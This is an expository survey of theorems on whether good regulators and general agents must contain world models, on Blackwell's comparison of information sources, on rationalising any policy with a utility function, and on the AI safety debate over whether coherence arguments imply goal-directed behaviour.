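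Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proved that the result holds anyway. Suppose that after some observation a regulator takes action a with probability q and action b with probability 1 − q, and keep the rest of its policy fixed. Let P_a be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took a at that point, and P_b the distribution if it always took b. The actual distribution is a mixture of the two, and because entropy is concave,

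H(qP_a + (1 − q)P_b) ≥ qH(P_a) + (1 − q)H(P_b).

If P_a and P_b have different entropies, the regulator should always take the action whose distribution has the lower entropy. If their entropies are equal but the distributions differ, sticking to either action is better than mixing them. Mixing is harmless only if the two distributions are identical, and then it is unnecessary. So an optimal regulator without needless randomness takes one fixed action after each observation.

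The same argument applies to two observations with the same posterior. If the regulator takes a after one and b after the other, we can treat them as a single observation after which it takes a or b with fixed probabilities. Either it can lower the entropy by always taking the same action, or the difference between the actions is needless. The regulator's action is therefore a function of its posterior. Harwood's proof also works when the outcome is partly random, and it doesn't need Conant and Ashby's simplifying assumption that all entropy-minimising regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

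The generalisation has the same limits as the earlier results. Harwood notes that a good regulator may respond to every observation the same way. He also calls the original theorem, Wentworth's first repair and his own theorem behavioural, because they relate a regulator's inputs to its outputs without establishing what is inside it.

### The thermostat objection

Harwood illustrated the original theorem with a thermostat that measures changes in the weather outside and responds to keep a room at a steady temperature. Richard Kennaway objected in a comment that an ordinary thermostat instead measures the temperature of the room, which is the outcome it controls. In the theorem, the regulator observes the situation and then helps produce the outcome, whereas in a thermostat the outcome feeds back to the regulator. Kennaway concluded that the theorem excludes every control system that senses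 the variable it controls.

Harwood replied that the process can be divided into time steps, so that the temperature at one step is both the outcome of the previous action and the observation for the next. Kennaway was not convinced, because the thermostat acts in continuous time and unrolling the loop produces an indefinitely long diagram. He also pointed to precision temperature controllers that sense only the temperature, adjust themselves by a standard formula, and show no sign of a model of the room. In the discussion of his generalisation, Harwood accepted that the theorem is a toy model and probably useless for most practical control engineering.

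Conant and Ashby had also considered feedback, but they regarded it as inferior because the regulator reacts only after something has gone wrong. For example, a cow's brain can respond to a fall in blood temperature, but its skin senses cold air before the blood cools. They held that feedback cannot reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero, and they concentrated on regulators that observe the cause of the disturbance. They believed their theorem covered both kinds, however.

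Harwood's reply does make the theorem apply to a single step. The thermostat sees a reading, which determines how likely each temperature outcome is under each action. But the theorem then implies only that the thermostat responds to its reading by a fixed rule, such as turning the heating on below 19°. Wentworth's theorem about memory adds nothing here, because if the user lowers the target temperature, the thermostat can take a new reading and doesn't need to store an old one.

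### What would count as a model inside the regulator

Control theory has a stronger result, the *internal model principle*, which does apply to feedback. Suppose a room needs 500 watts of heat to stay at its target temperature, and a controller supplies 250 watts for every degree below the target. The room will settle 2 degrees too cold, because the controller supplies 500 watts only at that error. If the controller also adds up its past errors and supplies heat in proportion to the total, the total stops changing only when the error is zero. The total alone then produces the 500 watts, so the controller contains something that corresponds to the steady heat loss. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* derives a version for linear systems in which the error can vanish only if the controller's equations contain the signal it has to follow as a factor.

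Thobani examines a more general version, in which a controller contains a model if it meets two criteria. Its states must follow a fixed rule of their own, and each state of the environment must correspond to a different state of the controller. The second criterion excludes the fixed golf putter. But Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension can meet both. The spring's length corresponds to the height of the ground under the wheel, so if the height changes by a fixed rule, the length does too. Yet the spring doesn't predict the ground ahead, and it carries information about the ground only while the ground pushes on it.

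Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour, and suggests that it may also need some ability to run without input from the thing it models. A controller could keep matching the environment without further input and still not be a model, Thobani argues, giving the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, and a low one drags it to the seabed. Radioactive decay in the rock serves as a clock. The rock's location and the time on its clock together determine the height of every later wave, so one can group the rock's states to match the waves exactly. But nothing uses the rock to predict waves, and one would already need to know the pattern of the waves to group the rock's states correctly.

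By this standard, the gardener's memory is a much better candidate for a model than the spring or the rock. It survives the loss of the newspaper, and she uses it to decide whether to hire the heater. The theorem about memory constrains not only her behaviour but also whatever she carries from morning to evening, including any notes. The theorem doesn't specify how she formed the belief or how she turns it into a choice.

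The memory also contains only the probability of frost. It doesn't include the fact that covers keep frost off plants, because the theorem takes the effects of her actions as given. If we count unknown effects as part of the situation, as with the wiring of the lamp, the posterior will include beliefs about them. But the theorem requires her to store those beliefs only if the best action in the tasks she may face depends on those effects. Richens and colleagues identify a family of goals rich enough to reveal how actions work in a controlled Markov process.

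## Recovering a model from an agent that serves many goals

The gardener needs to know the exact probability of frost only if the price of protection could be anything. In general, an agent that must serve many utility functions can discard less information than an agent that serves one. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a precise version of this for information about the situation.

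Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and a walker can hear one of three forecasts. Forecast A is right 90 per cent of the time in either kind of weather, and forecast B is right 80 per cent of the time. Forecast C always predicts rain when rain is coming, but also predicts it on 40 per cent of dry days. The table gives the expected losses of two walkers who make the best use of each forecast.

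| cost of getting wet | cost of carrying an umbrella for nothing | loss with A | loss with B | loss with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The walker who hates getting wet takes the umbrella whatever A or B predicts, so neither forecast helps that walker. But nobody could do better with B than with A, because reversing A's prediction at random one time in eight produces a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, exactly like B. No such procedure turns A into C or C into A, and the two walkers disagree about which is better. Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as good as another for every utility function exactly when adding noise to the first can produce the second.

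One direction of the proof is easy. If adding noise to A produces B, an agent that hears A can add the noise itself and then act as it would have acted on B. For the other direction, suppose no noise turns A into C. Treat C's predictions, "rain" and "dry", as actions, and list the probability of each action in each situation. The lists that an agent could achieve by responding to A, possibly at random, form a convex set, and C's list lies outside it. A plane separates C's list from the set, so some weights c(s, a) give C's list a higher weighted total than any list in the set. If the payoffs are v(s, a) = c(s, a)/p(s), this weighted total is the expected utility, so an agent with those payoffs does better with C than with A.

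If an agent keeps only a summary of an observation and must do as well as possible under every utility function, it must be able to reproduce the observation by adding noise to the summary. This requires the summary to preserve the posterior. Wentworth's condition on later tasks ensures that they vary enough to make this necessary. Constant utility functions add nothing to the requirement, because information has no value under them.

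### Agents that take goals as inputs

Blackwell's theorem takes the payoff table as given, so it doesn't cover information about what actions do. Richens and colleagues prove a result about that kind of information for controlled Markov processes in which some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent sees every state, receives a goal as input, and chooses its actions without randomising.

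The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal may also specify an action, and goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Each goal amounts to a utility function that assigns 1 to histories that achieve it and 0 to all others, so expected utility is the probability of success.

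Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, where δ is regret as a fraction of the best success rate. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside. An observer can estimate all the transition probabilities by giving such an agent goals and watching only its first action for each one.

### Finding where the agent switches

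When the operator opens a working machine, it breaks with probability 0.3. An observer who doesn't know this number can find it as follows:

1. Set the operator a goal that consists of a bet followed by N tries. The first action declares the bet. Opening the machine is a bet on at most k breakages, and leaving it alone is a bet on more than k.
2. The operator must then open a working machine N times, getting it to work again after each breakage. The operator achieves the goal if the number of breakages agrees with the bet.
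3. Repeat this with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and find k\*, the first value at which the operator bets on at most k.
4. Estimate the probability of a breakage as (k\* − ½)/N.

The goal has no deadline, so the operator can always get the machine working again, and nothing the operator does between tries affects the next try. The number of breakages therefore has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. An optimal operator makes the bet that is more likely to win. For N = 100, the chances near the switch are as follows.

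| k | chance of at most k breakages | chance of more than k | optimal bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.377 | 0.623 | more than 28 |
| 29 | 0.462 | 0.538 | more than 29 |
| 30 | 0.549 | 0.451 | at most 30 |
| 31 | 0.633 | 0.367 | at most 31 |

The operator switches at k = 30, so the estimate is 0.295. Each try has two sub-goals, opening a working machine and then getting the required result, so the goal has a depth of 201, including the initial bet. The same procedure with other states and actions gives the machine's other three probabilities. A binary search can find each switch in about seven questions.

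A single question reveals only whether the probability is above or below some threshold. Similarly, the optimal policy for a single reward function provides only 2 bits about this machine, by the n log₂ m theorem. A range of goals provides many thresholds for the same probability, as a range of prices does for the gardener.

### Regret and the length of goals

If the operator may have some regret, it can make the less likely bet, but only if that bet's chance of winning is at least 1 − δ times the other's, or equivalently at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). This limits where the switch can occur. The last column of the table shows the error that Richens and colleagues guarantee for N = 100.

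| regret δ | possible values of k\* | guaranteed limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 28 to 32 | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 24 to 36 | 0.145 |

Even an operator with a tenth of the best achievable success rate gives away the probability to within 0.06. The general guarantee is looser. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

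Since n = 2N + 1, the right-hand side equals √(P(1 − P)/(N(1 − δ))). The proof uses k\*/N as the estimate and applies a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which states that a binomial variable exceeds its mean by t or more standard deviations with probability at most 1/(1 + t²). At the switch, the chance of at least k\* breakages must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), so k\* is at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations above the mean. The same argument limits how far k\* can be below the mean.

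For any δ below 1, long enough goals give any desired accuracy. At δ = 0.9, the guaranteed error for this machine falls to 0.01 with 21,000 tries, while an operator with no regret needs only 2,100 to reach the same error. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The agent can still ignore rare events. If opening the machine broke it once in a thousand times, 100 tries would have a 90 per cent chance of causing no breakages. The operator would then bet on "at most k breakages" even at k = 0, and an observer could not tell the machine from one that never breaks.

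The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, such as having the machine work at the next step, its choices put no limit on any single transition probability. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with any value from 0 to 1.

The agent still needs to know which action is more likely to produce the desired state, and the n log₂ m theorem counts comparisons of this kind. But the agent's choice doesn't reveal how likely each action is to succeed. An operator who opens a broken machine would make the same choice whether the two actions repair it with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1 or 0.02 and 0.01.

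### An experimental test

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They questioned the agents with a simpler procedure that compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The average errors in the recovered probabilities include the following.

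| training steps | maximum goal length 10 | maximum goal length 50 | maximum goal length 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Increasing the length beyond 50 hardly helped. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, so the procedure seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

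At every amount of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked because their average regret was low. The procedure used only the agents' choices, but these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

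### Agents that randomise or see only part of the state

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that choosing at random lets an agent avoid learning the probabilities only if the agent is allowed a large regret. An operator who tosses a coin to choose a bet always has at least half the best achievable chance of winning, so an operator allowed a regret of one half need not know the probabilities at all. At any lower regret, the operator must choose the better bet more than half the time when that bet's advantage is large enough. The observer can then look for the value of k at which the operator switches from choosing one bet more often to choosing the other more often.

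The guaranteed limit on the error becomes

√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

For the breakage probability of 0.3 and N = 100, this is 0.069 at δ = 0, compared with 0.046 for an agent that doesn't randomise. At δ = 0.4 it is 0.109, compared with 0.059. The observer must also know how often the agent makes each bet, which a single choice doesn't reveal.

Cifuentes proves that the same guarantee holds if the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it, so long as the goals refer to the true states. For example, after declaring a bet, an operator who can't tell whether the machine is working can keep choosing at random between opening it and leaving it alone. Without a deadline, the operator will eventually have opened a working machine 100 times, so the bet has the same chance of winning as before. The operator only needs to know which bet is better, and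 may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has been achieved. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false. The result does fail if the goals refer to observations and every state looks the same, because an optimal agent then has no use for the transition probabilities.

Nayebi relaxes the requirement that the agent must do well at every goal. If δ̄ is the average regret over all transitions and values of k, the average error is at most

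t/√N + δ̄/c, plus a term of order 1/N,

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), and γ can be any number between 0 and ½. With γ = ¼, 10,000 tries and an average regret of 1 per cent, the two main terms come to 0.017 and 0.015. More tries reduce the first term but not the second, since an agent with low average regret may still fail completely at a few goals.

For agents that see only part of the state, Nayebi uses bets about future observations. An optimal bet for or against an event may not reveal its probability, because the agent should bet on the event whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. The observer learns more by letting the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds. With ten lotteries at evenly spaced odds, an optimal agent's choices give the probability to within 0.05.

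Nayebi also derives a requirement on memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories falls, on average, at least 37.5 per cent short of the best achievable success rate when it bets on whether the event will happen.

### Adapting to changes in the environment

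An agent with one utility function may also need a detailed model if it faces many environments. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes a single decision, which doesn't affect the environment, just as taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent what the change is, and the agent must still choose well. Each change is an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a particular value or alters its value by a fixed rule. The agent must also handle random mixtures of interventions.

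The walker with the original utilities should leave the umbrella at home when the probability of rain is below one half. Suppose an observer doesn't know the natural probability of rain, r. The observer tells the walker that, with probability θ, somebody will prevent any rain, so the probability of rain becomes (1 − θ)r. If the walker starts leaving the umbrella at home when θ reaches 1/6, the observer can infer that r = 0.5/(1 − 1/6) = 0.6.

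Interventions on other variables reveal what causes what. A low barometer reading is evidence of rain, but if somebody pushes the needle down by hand, the walker should ignore the reading. If somebody seeds the clouds, the walker should be more willing to take the umbrella. A walker who knew only that low readings and rain go together could not tell these cases apart.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all problems of this kind, an agent's optimal decisions under every such change determine the complete causal structure and the joint probabilities of all the variables that directly or indirectly influence utility. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to that regret, and some weak causal links may be undetectable. Conversely, someone with an accurate causal model can find a good decision after any such change.

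This can require more knowledge than achieving many goals in one environment. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities usually don't determine how variables within the same state affect each other. If the state includes both a barometer reading and the weather, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing whether the reading affects the weather.

### The assumption that the best decision varies

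Richens and Everitt's theorem rules out trivial cases by requiring that there be two probability distributions over the environment's variables such that no single policy is optimal under both. At least one difference between environments must therefore be relevant to the decision. A constant utility function fails this condition because it makes every policy optimal everywhere. Any problem with a dominant action also fails it, such as that of the commuter who cares only about staying dry.

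One pair of distributions is enough to satisfy the condition, yet by the theorem the agent must know about everything that influences its utility. This is possible because the theorem holds only for "almost all" cases, which excludes those that occupy no volume in the space of possible probabilities and utilities. For example, the daughter's exam result influences the equipment owner's utility, but no choice about the equipment reveals anything about the result. This case has no volume because almost any slight change to the payoffs would make the result relevant to the choice. Such cases may not be rare in practice, since people may have many concerns that are separate in this way.

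Constant utility functions also occupy no volume, so "almost all" excludes them. It doesn't exclude utility functions with an action that is strictly better in every situation, because that action remains dominant after a small change in the payoffs. The theorem therefore needs the condition that the best decision varies. Nayebi's results for partial observation similarly require each side of the bets to be clearly right in a reasonable share of cases. Otherwise, an agent that always made the same bet could have very low regret.

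### Are the required goals too unnatural?

Hardly anyone would want a machine to break at most 30 times in 100 openings. One could object that such a goal amounts to a question about a probability, so unsurprisingly only an agent that knows the probability can answer it. The theorem also requires unusually broad competence. The operator must bet before opening the machine even once, while a real operator could experiment first.

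Richens and colleagues defend their use of these goals on the grounds that they combine simple parts and give the agent a choice of routes. Engineers often specify tasks for robots and other agents in the same formal language, linear temporal logic, and many ordinary instructions have this structure. The maintenance robot has a similar choice between attempting a difficult repair and looking for an engineer. The proof needs only N goals for each transition, and Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would also work.

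Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most 30 breakages in 100 tries" covers more than 10²⁵ sequences of results when written out as a list of alternatives. The observer can instead give the operator two alternatives, as in the experiment: break the machine at the first opening, or open it s times without breaking it. The chances of success are 0.3 and 0.7ˢ. An optimal operator tries for the safe openings when s is 3, because the chance of three safe openings is 0.343, and for the breakage when s is 4, because the chance of four is only 0.240. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that the probability of a breakage is between 0.276 and 0.318.

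Cifuentes proves that, for agents that don't randomise and have regret below one half, the error falls in proportion to (log N)/N, where N is the maximum length of the runs. Few people would set even these goals, but they are short and easy to state, so the result doesn't depend on enormous lists of alternatives.

The objection about breadth is harder to answer. Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a model of its environment. This follows if "general" means that the agent's goals test every transition. But the proof works one transition at a time, so an operator whose goals never depend on what happens when it opens a working machine needn't know how often doing so breaks the machine. Nayebi likewise stresses that an agent's goals can't force it to make distinctions that those goals never test. Agents with narrower goals may therefore need only part of the model.

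### Whether the agent uses what the observer recovers

Richens and colleagues leave open whether the agent plans with the model that its policy encodes. But the information comes from the agent, because the same procedure works for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions. Unlike someone looking for the waves in Thobani's rock, the observer doesn't need to know the answer beforehand.

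The procedure would also work on a lookup table, but a table covering every goal and history would be impossibly large. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows exponentially with their depth even if each has only two alternatives, and much faster if the number of alternatives is unlimited.

The operator can place the bets on opening a working machine more compactly by storing the number 30 and betting on "at most k" whenever k is at least 30. This number divided by 100 is the probability of a breakage, so the operator has stored part of a model in the broad sense. But an operator that only ever compares the number with k makes no predictions with it and can't use it to decide whether opening the machine is worth the risk.

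The extraction can also miss knowledge that an agent has, because an agent with an accurate model may plan so badly that its choices don't reveal the model. Richens and colleagues note that examining the agent's internals might then recover the model when their procedure can't.

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a stored representation by altering the representation and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Richens and Everitt describe such a test on a neural network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed accordingly, even for positions unlike those in its training data. The network therefore used a representation of the current position, but the experiment did not establish whether it also represented how moves change the board.

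## Building a utility function that makes a given policy optimal

The methods for recovering a model from an agent's choices assume that the observer knows the agent's goals. An observer who knows only the policy may instead look for a goal that explains it. *Rationalising* a policy means finding a utility function, and a belief if needed, under which the policy is optimal. This is always possible, and there are two general ways to do it.

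### Two constructions that always work

A constant utility function makes every policy optimal. A reward function can do the same without looking constant. Suppose a machine's operator gets 0.9 when the machine starts working, −1 when it breaks, −0.1 when it keeps working and 0 when it stays broken. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted total is −1 if the machine starts out working and 0 if it starts out broken, whatever the operator does, even though the rewards look like those of someone who wants the machine to work. The reward for going from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is 1 for a working machine and 0 for a broken one, so everything in the discounted sum cancels except −Φ of the starting state. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function *trivial* if all policies have the same value under it.

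The other construction rewards the agent for doing what the policy does. Given a deterministic policy π, let the reward be

r(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

No policy can get more than 1 at any step, so none can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The policy π reaches this limit because it gets 1 at every step. Any policy with some chance of taking a different action is worth less. So π is the only optimal policy, apart from policies that differ from it only in states they never reach.

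Under the original reward for a working machine, the operator's worst policy was to open the machine when it works and leave it alone when it is broken. If the operator instead gets 1 for each step of following this policy, the four policies have the following values at γ = 0.9, including the present reward.

| when working | when broken | value if it starts working | value if it starts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
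| open | leave alone | 10 | 10 |
| open | open | 7.03 | 5.93 |
| leave alone | leave alone | 3.21 | 6.79 |
| leave alone | open | 0 | 0 |

The policy that was best for keeping the machine working is now the worst.

Skalse and Howe's paper instead uses a reward of 0 for actions that π might take and −1 for all others. If the process goes on forever, this only subtracts the same amount from the value of every policy. The difference matters if an action can end the process. Suppose π switches the machine off for good at the first step. With rewards of 1 and 0, the operator gets 1 for switching it off, but could get 0 now and up to 9 later by disobeying once and then following a policy that keeps the process going. With rewards of 0 and −1, disobeying can only lower the total reward, so switching the machine off is optimal.

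The same construction works for a policy with memory if the reward depends on the whole history. Skalse and colleagues credit Leike and colleagues with an earlier proof that such rewards can make any behaviour optimal, and add that rewards that depend only on the current state and action are enough for policies that depend only on the current state.

No utility function makes a policy that chooses at random the only optimal one. In any state, the expected utility of a random choice is an average of the utilities of the actions it might select. A random choice is therefore optimal only if all those actions are equally good, and then always taking one of them is optimal too. If the operator tosses a coin in both states, the policy might take any action, so Skalse and Howe's reward is 0 everywhere, which is again a constant utility function.

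### Where the knowledge goes

Neither construction requires the agent to predict anything. With a constant utility function, the agent values all outcomes equally, so every action is dominant and it needs no model. With a reward for following π, the agent values the act itself. Following π earns the full reward at each step whatever the transition probabilities are, so the operator only needs to see whether the machine works and know what π prescribes.

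An observer who knows that the operator is following a policy for its own sake therefore learns nothing about the machine by watching the operator. If the operator were instead following the optimal policy for keeping the machine working, the observer would learn 2 bits about the machine, assuming a uniform prior.

Whoever wrote the policy may have the knowledge, as with the card that tells the walker when to take an umbrella. An operator who values only obedience can keep the machine running without any model if an engineer who understands the machine supplies the instructions. The construction moves information from the agent's beliefs into its utility function, because specifying the reward for obedience means writing out the policy. This takes 200 bits for an arbitrary policy with 100 states and four actions.

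### What the outcome mapping rules out

A utility function can reward the agent for following a policy π only if the outcomes record what the agent did. If they record less, then depending on the outcome mapping, very few utility functions may make π optimal.

Suppose a machine has two switches, which produce outcomes X and Y as follows.

| | situation 1 | situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| first switch | X | Y |
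| second switch | Y | X |

An agent knows this table, sees which situation it is in, and always presses the first switch. If its utility depends only on whether the outcome is X or Y, its choice in situation 1 is optimal only if u(X) ≥ u(Y), and its choice in situation 2 is optimal only if u(Y) ≥ u(X). So u(X) = u(Y), and only constant utility functions make the policy optimal.

Now let the outcomes record the situation as well. Suppose X is tea, Y is coffee, situation 1 is the morning and situation 2 is the afternoon. The agent then gets tea every morning and coffee every afternoon, which is an ordinary thing to want. A utility function that gives the same drink different values at different times is called *state-dependent*. Its four utilities must meet only two conditions: tea must be at least as good as coffee in the morning, and coffee at least as good as tea in the afternoon. Four numbers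 drawn independently from a uniform distribution meet both conditions one time in four. If the outcomes instead record which switch the agent pressed, any utility function that favours pressing the first switch makes the policy optimal.

The argument for a constant utility function also depends on what the agent knows. An agent that believes the first switch always gives tea could press that switch because it prefers tea.

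In the example of the operator's machine, letting the reward depend on the previous state is enough to make any policy optimal again. If the reward depends only on whether the machine works, an operator who prefers a working machine should open it only when it is broken, and one who prefers a broken machine should open it only when it works. An operator who always opens the machine, or never does, must be indifferent between the two states. But opening the machine makes it more likely to change state, whether it is working or broken. If the reward may also depend on the previous state, an operator who gets 1 for each change should therefore always open the machine, and one who gets 1 for each step without a change should never open it. Each of the four policies is then uniquely optimal under some utility function that doesn't depend on the operator's actions.

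### How economists exclude indifference

Economists meet the same problem when they infer preferences from purchases. Suppose a packet of tea costs 2 and a packet of coffee costs 1 in the first week, and a shopper buys four packets of tea and one of coffee. In the second week the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys one of tea and four of coffee. The shopper spends 9 each week and buys more of whichever drink is more expensive. A shopper with a constant utility function might buy anything, including these seemingly inconsistent combinations, so without a further assumption no purchases could count against the claim that shoppers maximise utility.

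*Revealed-preference theory* therefore assumes *local non-satiation*, which means that for any basket of goods there is a better one that differs from it by as little as we like. In the example, each week's basket would have cost only 6 in the other week. The shopper had 9 to spend in the first week, so some basket slightly different from the second week's was both better than it and affordable. The shopper chose the first week's basket instead, so that basket must be strictly better than the second week's. The same reasoning applied to the second week gives the opposite ranking, so no locally non-satiated utility function fits these purchases.

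Sydney Afriat proved in the 1960s that if a finite list of purchases contains no contradictory cycle of this kind, some continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalises it. Hal Varian later restated the condition in a form that economists can easily check against data.

The test also depends on a packet of tea being the same good in both weeks. A shopper whose tastes changed between the weeks, or who enjoys buying expensive things, has not been inconsistent. Non-satiation rules out indifference between all outcomes, but it doesn't determine what may count as a different outcome.

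### Describing outcomes more finely

Philosophers have focused on that second assumption. In John Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. His preferences seem to be circular, and no utility function can represent circular preferences.

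Maurice can answer that staying at home after turning down Rome is one outcome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains is another. With four outcomes instead of three, his preferences no longer form a circle. This defence seems reasonable, since staying at home is cowardly in the second case but not in the first. However, if anyone may divide outcomes this way whenever their choices seem inconsistent, no choices are inconsistent.

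The same defence works for gambles. The theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives conditions under which an agent's preferences between gambles are those of an expected-utility maximiser. Many people break these conditions in the *Allais paradox*. They strictly prefer a certain million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also strictly prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. If utility depends only on money, the first preference requires

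0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and the second requires the reverse. But if getting nothing after refusing a certain million is worse than merely getting nothing, the two gambles no longer share an outcome and the contradiction disappears. It also disappears if the person makes the choices at different times and money may have a different value at each.

Broome's solution is to distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence then succeeds if cowardice is a good reason to care how he came to stay at home. A person who cared only which chair they were sitting in when they declined would have no such defence. This gives the consistency conditions content again, but it requires first judging which differences a rational person may care about. Someone who thinks reason places no limits on what people may want cannot accept this solution.

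James Dreier argues that the advice to maximise expected utility amounts to advice to have preferences that satisfy decision theory's conditions. Decision theorists construct the utility function from an agent's preferences, so an agent whose preferences satisfy the conditions already maximises expected utility, and any other agent has no such function to maximise. Whether the advice has any substance depends on how we describe the outcomes.

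### Does coherence imply having goals?

The question became a dispute in AI safety because of *coherence arguments*, which hold that an agent that doesn't maximise some expected utility will lose by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. Some researchers concluded that a very capable AI system would avoid such losses, and so would act like an expected-utility maximiser that pursues goals in the world, perhaps dangerous ones.

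Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that the fact that a system maximises some utility function doesn't show that it is goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument from the premises that all behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. For example, a robot whose motors follow a random number generator twitches aimlessly, yet some utility function ranks its exact sequence of twitches above every other. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is therefore consistent with any behaviour and doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

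The argument is valid, and the constructions at the start of this section prove its first premise. In the fruit example, the agent ends up with the same apple and three fewer pennies. That is a loss only if utility depends on fruit and pennies. If utility can depend on the whole history, the agent may enjoy trading in circles enough to give up three pennies for it. Defenders of coherence arguments mostly reply that the arguments were meant to be about utility functions over states of the world or resources, and that an agent with such a utility function can't explain away its losses.

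This reply needs a reason to expect utility functions of that kind, and coherence doesn't provide one. A utility function over snapshots of the world can't express some ordinary concerns, such as whether someone kept a promise. A better reason is that developers often train AI systems by scoring the results of their actions, which selects systems that are good at producing results that score well. This seems plausible, but it is a claim about how people build AI systems and doesn't depend on any coherence theorem.

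Competition might provide another reason, because markets can favour agents with consistent preferences about money even if most participants begin with other aims. Suppose schoolchildren trade pretend shares and care only about making the prices match their favourite numbers. None of them acts against their own preferences, but they leave easy profits for anyone who wants money. If some traders do want money, the others will soon run out of it and stop influencing prices. Without such traders, the children would keep trading as before.

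In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) takes goal-directedness to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues against Shah that coherence arguments create pressure towards it. An agent that already cares about outcomes is under some pressure of this kind, because inconsistent habits make the outcomes it wants less likely, which gives it a reason to correct them, but the twitching robot has nothing to gain by changing. The strength of the pressure therefore depends on how much the agent already cares about outcomes.

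### Testing for empty explanations

If every policy is optimal for some utility function, we need a way to tell informative explanations from empty ones. One proposal is to check whether the agent will pay for its choice. An agent that just happens to press the first switch has no reason to give up a penny to keep pressing it. If the agent at the two switches pays to press the first in both situations, it strictly prefers X to Y in one and Y to X in the other. No utility function over X, Y and money can explain this behaviour, provided the penny is worth the same whichever outcome the agent gets.

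This test also assumes that the agent prefers having more money, which is a version of the economists' non-satiation assumption. Without it, payment doesn't show a strict preference, because an agent whose utility function is constant over everything, including money, is indifferent between paying and not paying. The test doesn't rule out a utility function that rewards the act itself either, since an agent that values pressing the first switch will pay to press it.

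Another proposal is to look at every policy that is optimal for the agent instead of the single policy it follows. A constant utility function then stands out because it makes all of them optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what the full set of optimal policies reveals about the reward. A reward function R makes a given set of actions optimal exactly when there is some function Ψ on the states such that

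E[R(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality for the optimal actions and for no others. Ψ(s) is the value of state s under optimal behaviour, and the gap between the two sides is what the agent loses by choosing a.

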